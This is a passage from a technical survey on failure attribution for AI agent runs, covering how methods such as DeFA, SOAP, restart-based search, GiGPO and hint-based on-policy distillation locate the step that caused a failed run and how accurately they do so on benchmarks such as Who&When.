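1. A model first describes how the task should be done, using the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the failed result. It doesn't see the intermediate steps, because those may share the mistaken assumption that led to the failure.
2. It summarizes the run at several levels of detail and lists the steps that depart from the expected approach.
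3. It labels how pairs of suspicious steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. The search drops steps whose effects never reached the final result.
4. It keeps up to three candidates and considers, for each one, whether fixing it would have led to the right result.
5. It checks the steps next to its choice before it gives an answer.

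In the shop run, the search should label the closing message in step 10 as building on the edit in step 6 and trace the error back to the edit. FALAT identified the exact step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also traces causes, reached 37.3% and 17.0%. But in Zheng and colleagues' results, the newest models with a plain prompt score in the same range as FALAT or higher, so some of the benefit of such a procedure may disappear as models improve.

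The comparison in *DeFA* is more informative because every method used the same model. With GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, All-at-Once identified the exact step in 17.9% of all Who&When runs. Deng and colleagues' method, which builds a graph of how the steps depend on each other, reached 52.7%. The right step was among its final candidates in 83.2% of runs, so in about 30% of runs it shortlisted the right step but selected another. When the researchers kept the same candidates but removed the links showing how errors spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%. Distinguishing a cause from its consequences therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

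Near misses change the picture, though.

| Method with GLM-5.2 | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

With a tolerance of three steps, the simple prompt is almost as good as the graph. That precision may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. But the tolerance is generous on short runs, where an answer of "step 5" would count as correct for any error from step 2 to step 8. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time.

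### Does the model know more than it says?

A model's internal computation may contain information about an error even when its answer doesn't. When a model reads text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Using runs with a known decisive error, Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum, on the activations at the end of each step. They then used the probe to pick the most suspicious step in new runs.

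They tested seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Method, range over seven models | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompting methods | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between prompting and probing a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They also tried to get the model to use the information, through a method they named grafting. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. The researchers found a few heads that often focused on the decisive error in the training runs, chose a step by a vote among those heads, and strengthened that step's number in the heads that most affected the model's answer. Grafting beat the best prompt for every model, although some of the gains on the long runs were only one or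 two runs.

"Knows" may be too strong a word. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the prompted model never saw, so it could have picked up regularities of the benchmark, for instance that decisive errors usually come early or that certain kinds of step fail more often. The result shows that the activations contain usable information, but not that the model had identified the mistake.

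Jin and colleagues found a weaker signal when they compared activations without training a probe. The activations at the step with the decisive error were similar to those at the step before it and in the rest of the run. The two findings are compatible because a probe can pick out a few informative numbers among thousands, while a general measure of similarity includes them all. Jin and colleagues then trained a separate network on 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones to make the decisive step stand out. On Who&When, the network beat the strongest method they compared it with by 5.65 percentage points on the short runs and 9.19 on the long ones.

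### SOAP: learning from runs with only a "fail" label

Probes and trained networks need many runs in which someone has marked the failed step, but a developer with a log of thumbs-downs has only failed runs with no step marked. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed their method, SOAP, for that situation.

SOAP starts by having an open-weight model, such as Qwen3.5-9B, read a collection of failed runs. For each step, it averages the activations over the step's tokens, which gives one vector $v_t$. It then computes the main directions along which all these vectors lie. Since most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, the main directions largely describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band $C$ of neighbouring directions $d_c$ from the 20 strongest and measures how much of each step's vector lies along them:

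$$
q_t = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} (v_t \cdot d_c)^2, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{q_t + \epsilon}
$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly has a low $q_t$ and so a high suspicion score $S_t$.

The next part deals with downstream contamination. SOAP measures how much attention the model pays to each earlier step $i$ while it reads step $t$, and converts this into a weight $w_{i,t}$. Each step then receives some of the suspicion that fell on the later steps that drew on it:

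$$
\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}
$$

The method returns the step with the highest $\tilde S_i$ as the failed step. Suppose that in the shop run the edit in step 6 has a score of 5, the closing message has a score of 7, and the message is the only later step that draws on the edit. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the edit's score rises to 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 9.2. The message stays at 7 because nothing comes after it. The fraction is an average, not a sum, so an early step doesn't gain just from having many steps after it.

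With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP identified the exact failed step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also tested several variants and alternatives, which help show where the accuracy comes from.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| SOAP with random directions | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| SOAP without passing suspicion back | 39.2% | 33.3% |
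| Probe trained on SOAP's tuning labels | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| ErrorProbe, a multi-stage prompting method, with GPT-5 | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP does use some step labels. The researchers set aside 20% of the runs, about 25 short ones and 12 long ones, and used their labels to choose the layer of the model, the band of directions, the value of $\gamma$ and other settings. On the short runs, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 40.2% when each step passed suspicion back to all earlier steps instead of only the one it attended to most. A developer with no labels would have to guess these settings or borrow them from another dataset.

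The failed runs also contribute less than the headline figures suggest. When the researchers replaced the directions learned from those runs with random ones and chose the settings again, the method still did far better than chance. Learning from failed runs added 14 percentage points on the short runs and 9 on the long ones.

Passing suspicion back to earlier steps helped on the short runs but hardly at all on the long ones, where one would expect contamination to be worse. The gain on the long runs was 1.15 percentage points, equivalent to one more correct answer across three test sets of 29 runs each. The correction for contamination may work less well when many steps separate a mistake from its symptoms, but the test is too small to tell.

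SOAP's practical advantage is its speed. It took 0.38 seconds per short run, while CHIEF took about 24 seconds with the same model. SOAP also ranks all the steps, so a developer can check the top few. The failed step was among its top five in 91.0% of short runs and 50.6% of long ones. Five random picks would include it in about 60% of short runs and about 25% of long ones.

### Is there always one decisive step?

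All these scores depend on each failed run having one decisive error and on the label marking it correctly. Some runs contain two unrelated mistakes, each enough to ruin the result, so the run still fails if only one is corrected. In the earlier model with ten steps and a 5% error rate, 21% of failed runs contained at least two faulty steps. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would give the right result, but they mostly work with single steps because Who&When gives one label per run.

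Benchmarks also differ in how they define the decisive step. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check it, they blame the missed check, because the run could still have been saved until then. In the shop run, their definition might point to the narrow tests in step 8, while the usual one points to the edit in step 6. A model that reads the record perfectly could therefore still be marked wrong under one of the two definitions.

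*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experts disagree. The researchers hired three people with 5 to more than 10 years of experience in AI. Each went through the same 289 failed runs and marked every step that contributed to the failure, which took about 346 hours in total.

| Who marked the step | Share of marked steps |
|---|---|
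| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two of the three | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

Some of the disagreement came from the experts' different ideas of how to do the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about the decisive error, because each expert could mark several steps, and two experts may agree on the worst mistake but differ on minor ones. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose one step, agreed more. Their first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the uncertain cases and agreed on a final label.

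Deciding what kind of failure occurred is evidently easier than deciding exactly where it began, since people agree on it much more closely. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 among people who categorized failures in a software benchmark, which included separating an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code while it investigated, reached 0.833.

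In and colleagues argue that models score low on older benchmarks because of flaws in the benchmarks, not in the models. They had each model read a run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared the ranking with the experts' votes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. So models notice many of the same problems as experts. But a ranking can score well even if the model's first choice is often wrong, so the score doesn't show that a model can reliably name the decisive step.

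Another way to avoid doubtful labels is to create the errors on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one mistake, so the step where the failure began is known. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, All-at-Once found the exact step in 69.7% of 300 sampled runs, and DeFA found it in 80.3%. On Who&When, All-at-Once found it in 17.9%. Clearer labels may explain part of the difference, but inserted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and the runs tend to be shorter, so the higher figures may not apply to an agent's own errors.

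A more basic objection applies even to perfect labels. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no one can tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it by reading a finished record. They cite a study of multi-agent systems in which failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs. The shop agent may skip the invoice tests on most of its jobs and still usually succeed. Whether step 8 mattered this time depends on what the agent would have done if it had run the tests. FALAT and DeFA both have a model reason about such alternatives, but neither tries them out by running the task again from that step.

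## Finding the failed step by running the task again

A developer can answer Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection in practice by letting the agent try again from some point in the run and counting how often it succeeds, instead of imagining what would have happened if it had acted differently. Each attempt still gets only a pass or a fail, but many attempts together can show where the run went wrong. Every attempt needs a label, so nearly all of this work relies on automatic checks instead of users' clicks.

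### Restarting from each step

In the shop example, the developer could restore the files to their state after step 5, have the agent finish the task from there eight times, and check each result with a test that covers the invoices. Suppose six of the eight attempts succeed, but only one of eight succeeds when the developer repeats this from the state after step 6. The success rate has dropped from 75% to 12.5%, so step 6 most likely contains the error.

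In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used restarts of this kind to label the steps of solutions to math problems. A model finished each solution eight times from every step. Their "hard" label counts a step as good if at least one of the eight attempts reaches the right answer, and their "soft" label is the share of attempts that do. They labeled about 440,000 solutions, trained a process reward model on the hard labels, and used its scores as rewards after each step in PPO. For comparison, they ran PPO with a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

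| Mistral-7B, problems solved | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Scores for whole solutions | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Scores for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Scores for whole solutions already gave about 60% of the improvement, and step scores added the rest.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did without the reward model and ran the restarts during training. From each intermediate state $s_t$, the current policy finishes the solution $K$ times, and the average reward estimates the chance of success from there. The advantage of a step is the change in that estimate:

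$$
\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)
$$

With $K = 9$, each round of training took up to twice as long as ordinary PPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But the models learned more from each round, so the larger one matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in a third. PPO's critic was poor at estimating the chance of success. When Kazemnejad and colleagues gave it five possible next steps, it picked the best one about as often as random guessing would for most of the training.

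Eight restarts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the true rate from a point is 50%, the rate measured from eight restarts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 25 points. A developer would need about 200 restarts from each point for a 10-point drop to equal two standard errors. Training can tolerate this noise because the errors average out over many steps, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that even a few restarts per point worked well. The errors don't average out when a developer diagnoses a single run, so eight restarts can reveal a step that ruined the run but not one that made success slightly less likely.

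### What has to stay the same

A restart measures the effect of a step only under certain conditions, which Zhang states formally. Take the same restored state $s$ and try two actions in it, the agent's actual action $a$ and an alternative $a'$. If the same policy continues in both cases, with the same step limit, the same check of the result and the same sources of chance, then the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of

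$$
\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a']
$$

Restoring the state of a mathematical solution is simple because the state is just the text so far. An agent's state also includes files, databases and open web pages. If the developer gave the shop agent its record up to step 5 while `dates.py` still contained the edit from step 6, the restart would test a situation that never occurred. Zhang recommends repeating restarts that are supposed to be identical, to see how much the results vary on their own.

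The second condition, that the same policy continues, is easy to break. In *Math-Shepherd*, LLemma-7B finished solutions that other models had written, so the labels describe LLemma-7B's chances of success. If a stronger model finishes the agent's run, it may repair a mistake that the agent could not have, and the faulty step will look harmless.

The result also depends on which action replaces the suspected mistake. Restarting just before step 6 compares the agent's edit with whatever the agent usually does at that point. If it almost always moves the end date, almost all restarts from before step 6 also fail, and the success rate does not drop at that step. Restarts therefore find occasional mistakes more easily than habitual ones. To expose a habitual mistake, the developer has to supply a better action, for example by making the correct edit to `sales.py` and letting the agent continue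 from there. This is the experiment described in the definition of the decisive error, but it requires someone who already knows a correct action.

### Searching by halves

Restarting eight times after each step of a 16-step run takes 128 restarts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce this number in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to look for the first error. If at least one restart from the middle of the solution succeeds, the first half must be sound and the error lies in the second half. If none succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. The search then splits the suspect half again.

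Suppose the error is in step 11:

| Restart after | Successes out of 8 | Where the error must be |
|---|---|---|
| Step 8 | 5 | Steps 9 to 16 |
| Step 12 | 0 | Steps 9 to 12 |
| Step 10 | 4 | Steps 11 and 12 |
| Step 11 | 0 | Step 11 |

Four checkpoints and 32 restarts are enough. In general, for a run of $M$ steps with $k$ restarts per checkpoint, the number of restarts grows as $k\log_2 M$ rather than $kM$.

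The search goes wrong if all eight restarts from a sound checkpoint happen to fail. Where half of restarts succeed, the chance of this is

$$
0.5^8 = \frac{1}{256}
$$

The chance that every restart from a sound checkpoint fails rises quickly on harder tasks, to 10% when a quarter of restarts succeed and 43% when a tenth do. A single failure of this kind sends the search into the wrong half of the steps, and it never goes back. In the example, the search has to identify two checkpoints as sound, after steps 8 and 10. At a success rate of 10%, it would identify both correctly only about a third of the time. Luo and colleagues left out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model, partly to limit such errors.

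The search can also make the opposite error with agents. In a mathematical argument, one success is good evidence that the steps so far are sound, because a correct conclusion rarely follows from a false step. But an agent can notice a bad edit and undo it. If it does so in half of the restarts, the chance of at least one success out of eight is 255 in 256, so the search will almost certainly treat the bad edit as harmless. It will instead find the point after which the agent no longer recovers, which may come later than the original mistake. In the shop run, if some restarts from after step 7 included the invoice tests, the search would miss the edit in step 6 and identify the narrow tests in step 8 as the error.

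A developer can reduce this problem by recording the success rate at each checkpoint instead of only whether it is zero. Luo and colleagues trained step-scoring models on both kinds of label. The model trained on success rates classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on labels that recorded only whether the rate was zero.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million step labels, while restarting at every step produced 200,000. Luo and colleagues credit both the search and the reuse of earlier restarts as new solutions to search. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. They report that Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 competition problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, but a plain majority vote over 64 answers per problem reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by step scores added the other 2.2 points. For Gemma 2 27B, the weighting added 3.5 points.

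### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

GRPO already runs each task several times, and those runs often pass through the same states, such as a particular web page or room. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these overlaps instead of restarts. Its method, GiGPO, collects all the actions the agent took in one state and compares what followed each of them. An action's score is the final reward, discounted slightly for each remaining step, minus the average for that state. GiGPO adds this score to the run's ordinary GRPO advantage.

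Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop, the simulated online store. In one run, the agent clicks on the second item in the search results, sees that it is wrong, goes back and buys the first item. In another, it moves on to the next page of results and never finds the product. With a discount of 5% per step, the three choices on the results page come out as follows:

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Score |
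|---|---|---|
| Click on the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click on the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is right, and plain GRPO would have given the first two choices the same advantage. But the wrong click still gets a positive score, because the agent recovered from it and the only other run available for comparison failed. More runs through the same page would correct this only if the agent chose better in some of them.

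The comparison adds less than 0.002% to training time and needs no extra runs. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, and more than 9% on WebShop. Tan and colleagues later reported a slightly smaller gain for GiGPO on WebShop, where a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 72.8%. On ALFWorld, it improved from 77.6% to 90.8%.

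These benchmarks suit the method because a store has a limited number of pages and a house has a limited number of rooms. Several attempts at the shop's bug would start from the same code, but their files would probably differ after the first edit, leaving little to compare. Two visits to the same page can also differ in what the agent knows. When the agent returned to the search results, it already knew that the second item was wrong, which made the better choice easier.

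### Giving more weight to the steps that mattered

HCAPO, the method from Tan and colleagues whose gains over GRPO came up earlier, judges steps with the benefit of hindsight. After a successful run, the software shows the model the final result together with the situation before each action, and computes how probable the model now finds that action. The action's weight is this probability divided by the average for the run:

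$$
\rho_t = \frac{p(a_t \mid s_t, \text{successful result})}{\text{average over all actions in the run}}
$$

If the average is 0.6, an action with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.5 and a detour with a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.5. The software limits extreme values. The calculation takes about 8.3% of training time because the model only scores existing text, which is much faster than writing new text. Agents trained this way needed fewer steps on WebShop, about 5.8 per run compared with 7.8 with GRPO.

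HCAPO scored only 0.6 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld and 1 point higher on WebShop. The results varied by 1.3 to 3.2 points between training runs, and Tan and colleagues copied the GiGPO figures from the original paper, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. HCAPO also doesn't help with a thumbs-down, because when a run earns zero, it doesn't distinguish between the steps.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many of an agent's steps affect the reward. They took 294 states from an agent's attempts to answer questions with a search engine, had the agent choose a new action in each state several times, and let every attempt run to the end. In over half of the states, the choice made almost no difference to the reward. In about 10% of the states, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. With a pass-or-fail reward, that would mean between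 20% and 80% of the choices led to success. Choosing search terms and links affected the reward more than summarizing pages or writing the answer.

Testing every state this way would take too much computation for training, so the CARL method looks for states where the agent is uncertain what to do. It branches there, tries several actions, and scores each one by how much it changes the average reward of the runs that follow. CARL then trains the model only on actions from the states where it branched.

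| Model with 4 billion parameters, up to 32 actions per run | GRPO | CARL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a judge model accepted | 59.7% | 61.9% |
| Actions performed per question | 115.2 | 141.3 |
| Actions used for training per question | 115.2 | 32.0 |

CARL trained on 72% fewer actions than GRPO but performed 23% more, so it saved work only in the updates. A version limited to 10 actions per run performed about half as many actions as GRPO and did equally well. CARL's results depended partly on scoring each action separately. When Shen and colleagues kept the branches but gave every action the final reward of its run, the average score for how well the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell from 58.4 to 52.9.

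Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to where errors are. If an agent confidently makes a bad edit, CARL would probably not branch at that step and would leave it out of training. The setting was also unusually easy to restart. The agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and searching changes nothing, so restoring the text restored nearly everything that mattered.

### Counting which actions recur in failed runs

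Software engineers have long used a simpler way to find bugs from nothing but passes and fails. They run many tests, record which parts of the program each test used, and rank the parts by how strongly their use is associated with failure. This is spectrum-based fault localization. One common formula, Ochiai, gives each part $c$ the score

$$
S(c) = \frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{n_f\,(n_{cf} + n_{cs})}}
$$

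where $n_f$ is the number of failed tests, $n_{cf}$ is the number of failed tests that used the part, and $n_{cs}$ is the number of successful tests that used it.

For an agent, the parts are actions and the tests are runs. Suppose the shop's agent attempts the bug ten times from the beginning, and five attempts fail:

| Action | In failed runs | In successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the end date | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 |
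| Runs only the sales tests | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.79 |
| Reproduces the bug | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.71 |
| Corrects the comparison in `sales.py` | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.20 |

The bad edit ranks first and the narrow tests second, which is reasonable because both contributed to the failure. Ranking actions only by how many failed runs they appear in would have put the edit below reproducing the bug, a routine action that occurs in every run.

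Suppose that in the one successful run where the agent moved the end date, it later noticed the damage and undid the edit. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which applies the technique to agents, warns against counting such a run in the action's favor, because agents often repair their own errors. If we don't count that run as a success for the edit, the edit's score rises to 0.89. The method also counts each action only once per run, so repeating a command twenty times doesn't distort the ranking.

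*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use the technique to find errors in multi-agent systems. Its method, FAMAS, runs a failed task several more times. A language model then converts the records into short descriptions of who did what with what result, and groups those that mean the same thing. In one example, an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description at steps 3 and 21. A model given only the record of the failed run identified step 11, where a "file not found" message appeared, as the error. Four more runs, two of which failed, showed that the poor search recurred in the failures, while the successful runs used a better one.

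FAMAS identified the exact step in 29.35% of the runs in Who&When, about 50% more than the best earlier method in the comparison. DeFA, the method from the previous section that traces how steps depend on each other, later reached 52.7% on the same benchmark without rerunning anything, although it used a newer model. Rerunning a task therefore doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis than careful reading. FAMAS's count depends on the agent making the same mistake repeatedly, and it can't separate two actions that always occur together. According to *TrajAudit* (2026), FAMAS is also limited on coding tasks because it ignores the agent's written reasoning, which is important evidence about failures.

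### Step scores from outcomes alone

Another approach is to infer which actions help from what a model learned in training. A model trained on the outcomes of many runs probably comes to prefer the actions that led to success. PRIME, for mathematical reasoning, and iStar, for agents, use this idea to get step scores from outcome labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can get such scores from an existing model without further training.

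Their argument starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ under this penalty takes the reference model's probabilities and increases or decreases them according to each action's advantage:

$$
\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)
$$

Solving for the advantage gives

$$
A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}
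$$

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. If training raises the probability of an action from 20% to 60%, the action's score is $\beta \log 3 \approx 1.1\beta$. If the probability falls from 60% to 20%, the score is $-1.1\beta$. To score a finished run, the developer only needs to pass it through both models. The result also holds when tools and users respond unpredictably, which earlier versions of the argument did not allow for.

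In one test, agents attempted each task eight times, and the score was used to pick one attempt. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised the success rate from 33.1% for a typical attempt to 38.8% with Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. On Who&When, Oh and colleagues treated the step with the lowest score as the decisive error. On the long runs, this did about as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically to find such errors.

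The formula is exact only for an ideal policy and the reference model used in its training. Companies seldom release that reference model, so developers often have to substitute an earlier version. Oh and colleagues tested the effect of this substitution on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, with 128 attempts at each of 64 levels. With the true reference model, selecting by score found a successful attempt on every level. With a substitute, it did only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. They also chose how to combine the token scores separately for each kind of task, although a single fixed rule still beat the methods they compared it with.

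The more serious problem for finding errors is that the score reflects what training has made the model likely to do. If moving a shared date had fixed most of the bugs in its training tasks, the model would have become more likely to do it, and the edit in step 6 would get a good score. The score is therefore better at finding steps that go against the agent's training than mistakes that training has reinforced.

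### Why live requests are hard to replay

Restarting long runs uses many tokens. In the SWE-bench setup with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, eight restarts after every turn would mean 512 restarts. If each covers half the run on average, diagnosing one failure would take about 34 million tokens. A binary search over the turns would take 48 restarts and about 3 million tokens.

| Method | Extra work for one failed 64-step run | Use on a live user's request |
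|---|---|---|
| Restarts after every step | 512 restarts | Needs a restorable state and an automatic check |
| Search by halves | 48 restarts | Needs a restorable state and an automatic check |
| Counting recurring actions | Several complete runs | Needs a fresh start and an automatic check |
| Grouping by state | None, if other runs of the task exist | Rarely possible, since few users make the same request |
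| Hindsight weights | One more reading of the record | Only separates steps in successful runs |
| Progress advantage | A reading by each of two models | Possible if the reference model is available |

Being unable to return to an earlier state is often a bigger obstacle than the resources needed to rerun the task. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file, so it can't return to the state before that step. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that resets to an intermediate state are rare in reinforcement learning generally, but that text generation is an exception.

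Past conversations are just as hard to restore. If an agent asked a customer the wrong question at turn 4, the developer can't rerun the conversation from turn 3 eight times, because the customer would remember the first attempt. A language model could play the customer, as in ThinkingBox, but the restarts would then measure how the question affects the simulated customer, not the real one. The labels also come from users. The shop owner needed one click to complain about the original run, but restarting it eight times from each of two points would give the owner sixteen versions of the software to inspect.

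Some live failures can still become repeatable tasks. The shop's developer could copy the code as it was when the bug report arrived, replace the real orders with sample data, and write a test that compares the March invoices with the correct ones. The agent could then try to fix the bug repeatedly without affecting any customers. But to write that test, the developer needs to know that the invoices were wrong, and the thumbs-down didn't include that.

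## Adding step scores and written corrections

If the shop owner had explained the complaint instead of only clicking thumbs-down, the developer could have written the right test. Training can also use such an explanation directly, or use a judge model's score for each step. Either can help locate the error, but the judge can score a step wrongly and the user can suggest a bad fix.

### Combining step scores with the result

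When a program can check the result of a run, OpenClaw-RL adds the judge's step scores to the reward for that result. If $o$ is the reward for the result and the judge votes $m$ times on step $t$, the reward for the step is

$$
R_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}
$$

In the tool-use tests, the judge reads the task, the record so far, the action and what the agent observed next. It votes once per step there, and three times for agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI). If good and bad count as +1 and −1 for both results and steps, and the votes on a step agree, the possible rewards are:

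| | Judge votes "good" | Judge votes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The run succeeded | +2 | 0 |
| The run failed | 0 | −2 |

The judge's vote can cancel the run's label but can't outweigh it, so a good step in a failed run gets the same reward as a bad step in a successful one.

The software then compares this reward with the rewards at the same step number in other attempts at the task. GiGPO compares actions taken in the same state, but command-line states are hard to group that way. Matching by step number is cruder, because step 6 might be an edit in one attempt to fix the shop's bug and still be a search in another, and a search is less likely to go wrong.

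In the shop run, where nothing looked wrong until the end, step 6 would probably get the same reward of 0 as the sensible steps around it. The scores help when the next observation, such as an error message or an unchanged screen, shows that something went wrong.

In tests of OpenClaw-RL, step scores improved the results on both kinds of task:

| Share of tasks solved | Result only | Result and step scores |
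|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| GUI tasks | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The tool-use agent, which had 4 billion parameters, was tested on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, so a gap of 0.06 is about two problems. An earlier version of the paper reported a gap of 0.13 for the same comparison (0.17 against 0.30). The GUI agent gained only 0.02 on tasks it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

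Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison in *ClawGUI*, a system for training agents that operate Android phones. After each action, a judge model scores whether the action helped, based on the earlier actions and the screenshots taken before and after it. The software adds this score to a reward of 1 or 0 for the task's result.

| Training of a model with 2 billion parameters | Reward | Success on 117 tasks |
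|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1% |
| GRPO | Result only | 14.5% |
| GiGPO | Result and step scores | 17.1% |

Tang and colleagues attribute the last improvement to step-level feedback, but they changed the training algorithm and the reward at the same time. GiGPO had already beaten GRPO on other benchmarks without any judge, so the step scores may have contributed little. The improvement was also only three tasks, from 17 to 20. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is almost 5 percentage points, nearly twice the difference.

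The judge in *ClawGUI* had 72 billion parameters, 36 times as many as the agent. Some of the benefit of step scores may therefore come from what the larger model had already learned about using a phone. A developer whose agent is already among the strongest models has no much stronger model to use as a judge.

### Turning a comment into token scores

Suppose a user asks an agent to add Christmas Day to a file of public holidays. The agent replies "I'll add the date to `holidays.csv`" and creates a duplicate, because the date was already there. The user answers, "You should have checked the file first."

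A judge model would vote −1, and training on that label alone would push every token of the reply down equally. The comment also describes what the agent should have done. OpenClaw-RL uses that information through on-policy distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model scores the text that the model wrote. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

1. The judge decides whether the user's message contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge writes a short hint, such as "Open the file and check for the date before adding it."
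2. The software adds the hint to the original request.
3. The model reads the extended request and computes how probable each token of its original reply would now be. It doesn't write a new reply.
4. The software compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave without the hint.

The advantage of each token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$
A_t = \log p_t^{\text{hint}} - \log p_t^{\text{no hint}}
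$$

Here $p_t^{\text{hint}}$ and $p_t^{\text{no hint}}$ are the token's probabilities with and without the hint. Researchers call the model with the hint in view the teacher. These invented probabilities show how tokens in one reply can get opposite signs:

| Token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Advantage from the hint | Advantage from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
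| "I'll" | 50% | 60% | +0.18 | −1 |
| "add" | 60% | 6% | −2.30 | −1 |
| "the" | 70% | 70% | 0 | −1 |
| "`holidays.csv`" | 80% | 90% | +0.12 | −1 |

With the hint, almost all of the negative advantage falls on "add", where the agent committed to editing without looking. The file name gets a small positive advantage because it was right and because both probabilities are conditioned on the words before it. After "I'll add the date to", `holidays.csv` is a sensible ending.

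That is also a weakness of the method, because the calculation compares only the next token at each position and ignores how a different token would have changed everything after it. An early word that causes a problem three sentences later gets a negative advantage only if the hint makes the model less likely to write that word there.

At each position, a later version of OpenClaw-RL compares probabilities with and without the hint for the model's four most likely tokens, not just the one it wrote. Unlike a thumbs-down, this comparison can single out a token the agent never wrote. If "open" has a probability of 20% without the hint and 75% with it, its log-probability rises by 1.32, so training can make "open" more likely.

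The hint locates an error within a step but doesn't identify which step of a run went wrong. Like the judge's labels, each correction applies to the step just before the reaction, so a comment from the shop owner about the March invoices would affect the closing message instead of the bad edit. A developer could instead put the comment at the start of the record and rescore all ten steps. The edit might then become much less probable, but only if the model could connect the invoices to the shared date.

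Hints can also reveal too much. If a hint contained the result of a search, the teacher would assign a fairly high probability to stating that result without searching, and training would teach the agent to guess. In the tool-use tests, the judge's instructions therefore forbid hints that reveal a tool's output or the final answer, and allow only hints that point to the idea or procedure the agent missed.

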